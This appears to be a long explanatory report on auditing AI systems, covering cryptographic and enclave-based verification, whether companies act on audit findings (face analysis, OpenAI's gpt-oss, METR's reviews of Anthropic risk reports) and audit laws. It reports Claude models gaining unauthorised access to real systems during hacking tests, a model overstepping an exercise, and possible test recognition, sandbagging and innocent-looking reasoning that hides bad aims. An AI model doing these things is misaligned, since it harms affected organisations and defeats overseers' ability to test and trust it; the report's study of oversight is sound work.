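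Anthropic released its code, and anyone can download Maverick's weights, so outsiders can repeat the FlashProve tests. Anthropic's team also used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's main security guarantees. Two programs can check FlashProve proofs, a fast one for daily use and a slow one written in Lean, and they agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe exactly the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Anthropic presents FlashProve as intermediate progress, and an auditor should treat it as a promising prototype for now.

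Auditors who already have the weights may not need zero-knowledge proofs. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) proposes that the host send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity with its answer. An auditor can run the same text through their own copy of the model and compare fingerprints. A mismatch can reveal an unauthorised change to the model. This method suits an embedded evaluator better than a member of the public, who would have to trust that evaluator.

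### Secure hardware

Another way to prove that a particular program ran is to use a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a computer that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hashes with a key built into the chip, producing a statement called an attestation. Outsiders who have inspected a program can be confident that the enclave ran it if the program's hashes match those in the attestation.

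*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running AI safety benchmarks inside such enclaves. The developer supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the tests, and neither has to show the other what it supplied. The attestation links the result to a specific model and set of test conditions. Audit staff cannot change the result afterwards without someone noticing, but people still choose the tests and write the grading rules. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* therefore goes too far when it describes this as removing the need to trust the audit organisation's staff as well as its infrastructure.

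OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. To avoid risking real secrets, the partners used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests.

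A researcher wrote the evaluation program using a mock model and mock data. Both organisations read the program, checked the enclave's attestation, and approved the exact code that would run. They then sent the model and data to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the program, returned the results only to the researcher, and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the work. The participants also found the technical details hard to follow and wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

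The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint test, but it used only five rows of data and a tiny model, so it provides little evidence about a frontier audit. Large models run on many chips at once, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a company with a closed model might refuse to allow.

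OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later project that used real secrets. AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves on Google's cloud. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. Hiding the prompts keeps a company from preparing its model for them, which was one of the conditions that Brundage and colleagues wanted for private testing.

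Keeping test questions secret makes an audit's result harder for the public to judge. Evaluators could publish a cryptographic commitment to the questions before the test and reveal the questions once they no longer plan to use them. Readers could then check that nobody had swapped the questions after seeing the score.

### Trust, speed and cost

Secure hardware is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from a GPU enclave at less than 5%, compared with a factor of 72 or more for FlashProve. An enclave can also run a long agent task, because the hardware doesn't have to turn every step into a mathematical condition.

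Relying on hardware attestations means readers have to trust more organisations. They need to believe that the chipmaker built the hardware correctly and protected its keys, and that whoever checks the attestations is honest. NVIDIA and Microsoft checked them in OpenMined's pilot, though another organisation could have done so. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack secure hardware, and *Attestable Audits* cites BadRAM, a practical attack that works through a computer's memory.

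Physical possession of the chip is a particular problem in an audit. noze points out that NVIDIA does not claim the H100 protects against sophisticated physical attacks. A hospital renting an enclave from a cloud company may reasonably ignore such attacks, but an auditor who suspects an AI company of cheating can't ignore them if the chip is in that company's own data centre, where its engineers have the time and skill to attempt one. Putting the enclave in a neutral facility would reduce the risk.

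A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in the machine that produced it. Readers rely on the mathematics and on the proof-checking program, which many people can inspect. Some versions of ZkAudit also depend on secret numbers that the participants in a one-time setup must destroy. More than 75 people or groups have taken part in that setup, and it is secure if at least one of them was honest. FlashProve instead relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

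| Method | What readers have to trust | Speed and cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second auditor | The auditor's honesty and skill | Repeats part of the expert work | Both auditors may lack the same evidence |
| Statistical identity test | That the reference answers are genuine and the host does not recognise the test | Under $1 per test for Gao and colleagues | Misses small or occasional changes |
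| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the checking software | At least 72 times normal GPU time with FlashProve; 17 seconds to check 1,024 tokens | Short texts only, and nothing outside the calculation |
| Secure hardware | The chipmaker, the attestation service and the machine's physical security | Less than 5% slower, plus time to agree on the program | Physical attacks and flaws in the hardware |

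*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) compares these techniques. It recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits that others may want to check again later, proofs of a random sample for a constant stream of requests, and secure hardware where the people relying on the result are willing to trust the chip.

The methods also work well together. An AI company could run a long test in an enclave, use zero-knowledge proofs for a few short answers, and let outsiders run weekly identity tests, which take little compute. If an identity test failed, the auditor would know to demand a proof. The most urgent use may be to show that the company is still running the audited version. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers at the event gave this use considerable attention, and concludes that it is feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

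### What a valid proof leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof would not have exposed the false claim in the hiring case. If the company had committed to its log of 2,000 applicants and proved that the ratio was 0.83, the proof would have been valid, because the calculation was correct for those 2,000 people. Cryptography can prevent a company from changing its data after committing to it, but it cannot reveal whether the company left applicants out.

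The commitment could still have helped. The company could not have changed the log afterwards, so if an applicant rejected by the filter had asked for proof that the log included them, the company could not have provided it. This works when the people affected know that they should be in the data, as job applicants do. People whose conversations a chatbot company omitted from its safety statistics would probably never ask for proof.

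Training data raises a similar problem. With ZkAudit, a developer can prove that it trained a model on a committed dataset, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that this does not protect against poisoned data, meaning data manipulated to change what the model learns. If the labels in a medical dataset are wrong, a developer can still produce a valid proof that it trained the model on them.

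A correct score also does not mean that the test was good. A company might prove that its model solved none of 300 hacking tasks, but the model might have failed because the prompts were poor, because the tasks were too hard for any model, or because it recognised the test and held back. The proof would be valid in all three cases, and only someone who understands hacking and the model could tell them apart.

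Companies can also run many tests and prove only the best result. Suppose an unsafe model passes a test by luck 10% of the time. A company that runs the test 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one pass, and can publish a valid proof of it. To prevent this, the company and the auditor could register their plan in advance and number every run in a public log. If each entry contains a hash of the one before, nobody can delete a failure without breaking the chain. AAL-4 audits would rely on such tamper-evident logs, but the logs cannot show a test that someone ran privately and never entered.

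Proofs can support part of an auditor's reasoning. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic could in principle have kept its benchmark scores private and still proved how fast they had risen. But no proof could have shown that METR had chosen the right assumptions for that calculation, and readers can judge those assumptions only if the auditor explains them.

The hardest thing to prove is that a company has no undisclosed models. A company can commit to five models, prove that each of their answers came from them, and not disclose a sixth that only its own staff use. Constantin reports that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models, but they would first need to know about all the chips. For that they would need purchase records, data on electricity use, inspections of data centres, and employees willing to report undisclosed models.

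## How audit findings change AI systems

Even a finding that anyone can check changes nothing until someone acts on it. Remediation, in which the audited company corrects the problem, usually takes five steps. The auditor reports a specific finding, the company makes someone responsible for it, that person arranges a fix, someone retests the system, and the company or the auditor publishes what happened. If each step independently has an 80% chance of success, all five succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

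In the hypothetical hiring case, if an auditor reported only that the software "may disadvantage women," the company could respond with almost anything, including a training course for recruiters. It would be harder to evade a report that the employment-gap filter rejected 200 of 1,000 women but only 50 of 1,250 men, and that the selection ratio was 0.69 when those applicants were included.

One person then needs the authority to remove the filter and a deadline for doing so. Otherwise, the engineers who maintain the scoring model and the recruiters who asked for the filter can each assume that the other group is dealing with it. The engineers may have no say over the filter, and the recruiters may never read the audit report.

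A fix can fail even when the company does exactly what the auditor suggested. Removing the filter raised the ratio to 0.83 in the second audit, but it would have failed if the scoring model had also marked people down for gaps in their employment and selected only 10% of the 250 applicants whom the filter used to reject. The software would then have selected 365 of 1,250 men (29.2%) and 220 of 1,000 women (22%), a ratio of 0.75, which is still below the 80% criterion.

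Only a retest would show whether a company has fixed the problems an audit found. Companies may skip it because it costs money and could embarrass managers who have already announced that they solved the problem. If nobody publishes the results, an employer who read the first report can't tell whether the software has improved. Publication does not guarantee a fix either. New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to publish audit results but not to correct what the auditors find.

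### Face analysis before and after an audit

The classic test of whether companies fix what an audit finds involved software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products had error rates below 1% on lighter-skinned men but were far less accurate on darker-skinned women.

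*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
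| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon's product misclassified the gender of 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon disputed the result, arguing in part that the researchers had used an outdated version and that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are.

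The comparison between the named and unnamed companies cannot show that the audit caused the whole difference between them, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017. If Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women was 50% then, it improved by more percentage points than IBM did, without being named, but if the rate was already 31%, it did not improve at all.

The comparison covered only five companies, and no one had assigned them to the two groups at random. Face software was improving anyway at the time, and Microsoft, IBM and Megvii may already have been planning updates. Amazon and Kairos could also read the first audit, and if it prompted them to improve, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

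Error rates fell most, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, for darker-skinned women, the group that the audit had highlighted, but this group also had the most room for improvement. At IBM, the group's error rate fell by about half while the overall rate fell by almost two-thirds, which looks more like a general upgrade than a repair aimed at the finding. At the other two companies, both rates fell by similar proportions. The audit very probably hastened the updates, given their timing and the publicity, but nobody can say by how much.

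Companies still faced the question of whether to sell this technology after its accuracy improved. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software. Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governed its use, and in 2022 it announced that it would retire features that guessed people's gender, age and emotions. The audits, which had measured errors in guessing gender, gave critics of the technology some of their best-known evidence, but the companies were responding to a much broader argument about policing and surveillance.

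### Seventeen recommendations for gpt-oss

When a company releases a model's weights to the public, its only good opportunity to act on an audit is before the release. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Anyone can download and retrain the model, and OpenAI cannot recall the copies.

Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for biological and hacking tasks to find out how dangerous someone could make it. Its researchers checked whether the model reached "High" capability, as defined in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. To review the method, METR staff read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, and then questioned the researchers.

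The review produced 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine. METR's own table adds up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full ability | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
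| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations (83%) but only three of the other 11 (27%). Putting the urgent ones first is sensible for a company short of time, but the overall adoption rate of about half does not show this difference. OpenAI may have counted as met an urgent recommendation that METR classed as only partly met.

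Several of the changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert score on every one of the company's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's result on that test might decide its classification. OpenAI corrected faults that had made scores on an earlier version of the test too high, and reran all the models. It also added training data that resembled the test more closely, which it made by using o3 to insert mistakes into biology protocols.

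METR asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. OpenAI later published results for a version of its model it had trained only to stop refusing. It also stated its assumptions about an attacker's computing power, expertise and data.

METR was generous in counting some recommendations as implemented. For example, it had asked for graphs showing how performance on the biology and hacking tests rose when the model did more computation per question. OpenAI supplied them for only one test, and METR counted the recommendation as implemented.

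The six urgent recommendations were for better estimates of the danger or a clearer account of how OpenAI judged it, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to release a model at all. None was for a change that would make the released model safer. METR suggested only one safeguard, as a low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it.

### What the reviewers could not recommend

Before the review began, OpenAI limited which recommendations were in scope. Each had to concern additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had included safeguards. METR was not asked whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and it did not consider what might happen if a well-funded biology company retrained the model extensively and published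 the result for others to build on.

The time limit has a practical justification, because advice that takes six months to follow is little use for a release planned for next month. But the limit would have excluded, for example, a long laboratory trial of whether beginners do better with the model's help. OpenAI also controlled the release date, and a company that sets both the deadline and the rule that advice must fit it can achieve a high adoption rate without hearing the most demanding advice. A fairer record would list the recommendations that reviewers ruled out for lack of time, so that someone could take them up before the next release.

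OpenAI only partly met METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It replied that it makes this judgment through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threats, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk, which it had registered in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

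OpenAI's o3 beat experts on three of the four biology tests, so it would already have qualified as High under a rule that required beating them on three, but not under one that required all four. OpenAI may well have a better rule than either, but outsiders who don't know the rule cannot tell whether a new result meets the threshold, or whether the company changed the threshold after seeing the result. METR suggested a workable compromise in which a company can update its thresholds regularly but shares them with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

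The public record of this request is also incomplete. In its account of OpenAI's response, METR originally described differences between the draft and published versions of OpenAI's paper. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it treats drafts as confidential. The removal did not change METR's conclusions, but the comparison could have helped readers see what the recommendation had changed.

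### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The gpt-oss review covers a single release. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026, and those reviews give a better idea of whether criticism has a lasting effect.

The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. They argued that there was very little risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion but raised objections, which it graded as minor if they were very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, significant if they added real uncertainty about some claim, and critical if they would probably change the conclusion.

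An earlier draft of METR's review of an Anthropic report listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were dropped as Anthropic revised its report and answered questions. For example, METR had asked Anthropic to summarise redacted evidence about how much more capable Claude Opus 4 was than an older model. Anthropic then disclosed in the public report that it had given the reviewers an estimate of the increase in computing power behind the improvement.

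METR also had unresolved objections to Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It replied that a model might pursue a simple bad aim without writing any reasoning about it, especially if its training had put pressure on what it wrote. A model penalised for suspicious reasoning might learn to write innocent reasoning instead of behaving better. METR thought this unlikely to create a serious risk in Opus 4, largely because the model's abilities were limited.

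METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covered a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it had two main objections. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without studying in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. Anthropic's main evidence that the model lacked dangerous abilities was also a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not think would reliably detect such abilities as they emerged. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment.

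Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for this review, and some answers led METR to withdraw or downgrade objections. For example, METR had questioned the evidence on whether training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic shared the results of further automated scans and described a human check of the 4% of tasks that a scan had failed to process. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

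In another answer, Anthropic disclosed faults in an experiment that measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and said the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but METR also thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

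Private answers like these can settle an issue for the reviewer alone. Anthropic's report did not include the new information, so its readers had only the weaker argument and METR's assurance that better evidence existed. METR did mark each issue that private correspondence had resolved. It also expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised draft METR had reviewed, and promised another review if the published changes materially affected its opinion.

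### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

In May 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but did not agree that the company's evidence established this. It criticized faults in the staff survey, such as the miscounted answer, and objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI might speed up research substantially, and so increase the danger, long before it could do all the work.

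A weak argument is worth criticising even when one accepts its conclusion, because a company will probably use the same argument for its next model, when the conclusion may be false. Suppose that a small survey has a 95% chance of giving a reassuring result if a model is safe, and an 80% chance if it is dangerous. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance of danger should lower that only to about 8.6% after a reassuring result. The survey would therefore justify almost none of the confidence that the report claimed, and it would probably give the same result for a dangerous model.

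METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more finely graded answers. It also recommended that Anthropic report other kinds of evidence that could give earlier signs of AI progress. In response, Anthropic planned changes to its report. In the updated version of *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR dropped its complaints about how Anthropic had presented the evidence, but still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

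The survey appears in both the March and May reviews, but this does not prove that Anthropic ignored criticism, because both reviews covered reports first written in February, before METR had published either review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is a fairer test of how it responded. In that report, Anthropic revised its threshold for the automation of AI research, changed how it governs and reviews its risk reports, and listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. It also included a review of the misalignment section by its own model, Claude, which does not replace outside review.

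Listing evaluation awareness as a limitation makes the report more candid without making the tests more realistic. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues still thought the August report's case was inadequate. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A year earlier, METR had given limited ability as a reason for reassurance about Opus 4. That reason gets weaker as models improve, so a company that wants to keep concluding that the risk is low needs better evidence of other kinds.

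The issue of grading pressure on models' reasoning, which METR had raised in the first review, also came up again. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz says Anthropic exposed models' reasoning to this pressure "quite a lot".

The evidence about automated research improved. By November, METR could study internal data on acceleration instead of relying on a small survey, but the data were still inconclusive. Over the year, Anthropic was quickest to correct wording and supply missing facts, while objections that called for new experiments, or for an account of how models behave when they suspect they are being tested, remained open much longer.

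### An incident found while preparing for a review

An audit can also uncover a problem before the auditor examines anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that on July 30, 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being tested on their hacking ability. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had connected them to the open internet.

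Anthropic had found the three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, its staff began assembling transcripts to share with METR and noticed a set the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

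The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity. The wider search is much more reassuring than the first, although it still relied on Claude to recognise bad behaviour by models from the same family.

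Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident in August, but it might not have done so without the planned review. Giving an auditor a complete set of records means working out which records exist, and this can expose gaps in an earlier internal search. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and published the details, including the failure of its first search, though it could have kept quiet about what it found.

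The January incident affects how one reads METR's March review. METR had said that it would be less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record was reasonable to count, and the January incident happened in a test of an early version, not in public use. But that version had already broken into a real system without Anthropic or its reviewers knowing. METR's first review, in October 2025, had included recommendations about tracking incidents. It is unclear whether a better tracking system would have caught this incident in January, but it went undetected for about seven months.

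Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models, but had not yet found a fix that worked.

The incidents seem to have led to larger changes than the reviews did. Cotra notes that after a run of such cases, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing down reinforcement learning, training in which models learn from rewards, to improve safety. Anthropic also raised its published rating of the risk from misaligned models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed the increase to the incidents in hacking tests but said its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". METR's objections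 to those arguments had not had the same effect on the rating, perhaps because METR had agreed with the conclusion each time.

Testers have also had to correct their own practices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time, but no longer is.

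### Fixing the test result and not the problem

Critics of auditing object that a company under pressure will improve whatever the auditor measured without fixing the underlying problem. It might train a model on the test questions, or block the exact prompts in the report but not similar ones. This could also happen unintentionally, if the model learns to behave well when it detects a test.

Cotra writes that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed a scenario in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at spotting tests, or both.

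A milder version of the objection applies to the face-analysis study. Raji and Buolamwini had to use the same photographs as the first audit to make a fair comparison, so they could not measure how much the products improved on other faces. A company could have tuned its product to pictures of politicians, who mostly face the camera in good light.

This objection is weaker when the test measures the harm itself. If the hiring company selects women at 83% of the rate for men, counting every real applicant, then it has improved the outcome for women that the criterion was about, even if it did so clumsily or the software is still unfair to older applicants. The objection is strongest when auditors test a small sample of situations and generalize to all the others, as they do with claims that a model cannot assist with cyberattacks.

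Auditors can keep some test questions secret to check whether a company's fix works beyond the published ones. Suppose an auditor writes 400 questions about a model's safety, publishes 200 with the first report and keeps the other 200 hidden. The model passes 60% of both sets. After the company's fix, it passes 90% of the published questions and 65% of the hidden ones. The company could truthfully announce an improvement of 30 percentage points, but the model improved by only five points on the hidden questions, and with 200 questions a change that small could easily be due to chance.

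Hidden questions become less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody leaks them. If the company submitted 20 equally good versions of its model and kept the highest score, luck alone would raise the result by about six points, assuming the scores varied independently. Auditors therefore need to limit the number of attempts and replace some of the questions each time. They also need questions that test the same weakness in different ways, because a model that has only learned to refuse a particular wording will fail when someone makes the same request in another language or splits it into several harmless-looking parts.

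Who does the retest also matters. After *Gender Shades*, IBM announced a new version of its product and reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women in its own test. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM may not have been dishonest, because choices such as how to count uncertain answers can change a score considerably. But a customer who had only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was almost solved.

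The original auditor is better placed than the company to retest the system, but it has some incentive to find that its own recommendations worked. A separate team, like the colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat, could repeat the original test to measure the change and add its own hidden tests to see how far the change extends. If the two results differ widely, the company should reopen the finding instead of marking it resolved.

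## Legal duties to be audited and oversight of auditors

Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let METR review its risk reports. A law can make such reviews mandatory. How much the law achieves depends on whom it covers, what standard the auditor applies, how often audits take place, who picks the auditor, who sees the report, and what happens after a bad report.

New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. On July 6, 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* made Illinois the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, have written a discussion draft of a federal law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence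 Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026). Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, though no law requires them to.

| Regime and status | Who is covered | Standard | How often | Who picks the auditor | Who sees the report | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force:** New York City hiring law | Employers using certain automated hiring tools | None to pass; the auditor calculates selection ratios | Yearly | Usually the employer or the software's seller | The public, in summary | No duty to fix anything |
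| **In force:** EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | The Act's duties and any codes the platform has joined | Yearly | The platform | Regulators in full, the public with redactions | Adopt the recommendations or explain why not |
| **In force:** EU AI Act, with a voluntary code | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | The code's rules on evaluating models | For each new model, with exceptions | The developer | The EU's AI Office | Possible fines for breaking the Act |
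| **Enacted, audits from 2028:** Illinois | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The Act, including the company's own safety framework | Yearly | The developer | The state and the public, with redactions | Possible penalties, but no duty to follow the recommendations |
| **Voluntary:** White House accord | Six signatories | The company's own controls | Not fixed | The company | A committee of the company's board | The company decides |
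| **Proposal:** House draft | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The Act, and whether safeguards are adequate | Every six months | The developer, from a list of licensed auditors | A federal agency | The developer reports its response, and the auditor judges it |

### New York City's hiring law

Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor divides each sex, racial and ethnic group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group, as in the invented hiring case. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.69 could publish the figure and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

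The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that tells recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply. The employment-gap filter might also fall outside the law, which covers tools based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods, because such a filter can be a single hand-written rule.

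For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and the required notices from 13. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report is violating the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department responsible relied largely on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Few applicants know that software rejected them, let alone that the employer skipped an audit, so a department that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

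An employer that skipped the audit therefore ran little risk, with fines of at most $1,500 per violation, while one that published a poor ratio gave potential plaintiffs evidence. The public reports probably make hiring software look better than it is. Later laws can avoid part of this problem by using thresholds that companies cannot interpret for themselves. Illinois bases its thresholds on annual revenue and the amount of computation used in training, and a company with $10 billion in revenue cannot plausibly claim to be below $500 million.

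### Europe's two laws

The Digital Services Act requires each very large platform to pay for a yearly audit of whether it has met its duties. Those duties include assessing and reducing the risks from its recommendation algorithms, so the audits cover some AI systems even though the law is about platforms. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance and give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

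If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor recommends specific measures. The platform has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not, and it later publishes both the audit report and its reply. Had a similar rule applied to the gpt-oss review, OpenAI would have had to publicly explain its decision on each of the eight or nine recommendations it did not adopt. Such a rule imposes little burden and still lets a company reject bad advice. The Act also allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for violations, so a platform has reason to take a negative opinion seriously.

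The EU AI Act is weaker on outside audits of general-purpose models. It requires developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, to test their models and reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. The Act doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, but a code of practice published in July 2025 as one way to show compliance does require outside evaluation in some cases. Developers that sign it must use qualified outside evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or unless they looked early and found nobody suitable.

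That second exception is realistic, given how few qualified evaluators there are, but a developer could qualify for it after a half-hearted search. Signing is also optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

The AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, but the software's maker would normally assess its own compliance. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. For several years, therefore, an audit of hiring software may be legally required in New York but not in most of Europe.

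### What Illinois auditors will check

The Illinois law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. From January 1, 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Catastrophic risks include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property.

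The auditor must be competent in frontier AI safety and must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The law includes some of the fee and ownership rules that evaluators recommend. It also lets the developer restrict note-taking and require auditors to read files on its premises.

The most important limitation is that the audit only checks whether a company has followed its own framework. Suppose the framework commits the company to test each new model on 300 hacking tasks and to delay release if the model solves more than 5% of them. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the tasks and respected the limit. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 300 tasks are enough or whether 5% is a sensible limit. Because the law also lets the state penalise a company for failing to follow its own framework, a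 company faces less risk from an audit if it promises less, and the least risk if its framework is vague.

There is a good argument for starting with compliance anyway, because an auditor can reach a clear opinion about whether a company kept a promise, while experts still disagree about what would make a frontier model safe enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge. But the state could at least set minimum requirements for how specific a framework must be, so auditors have something definite to check.

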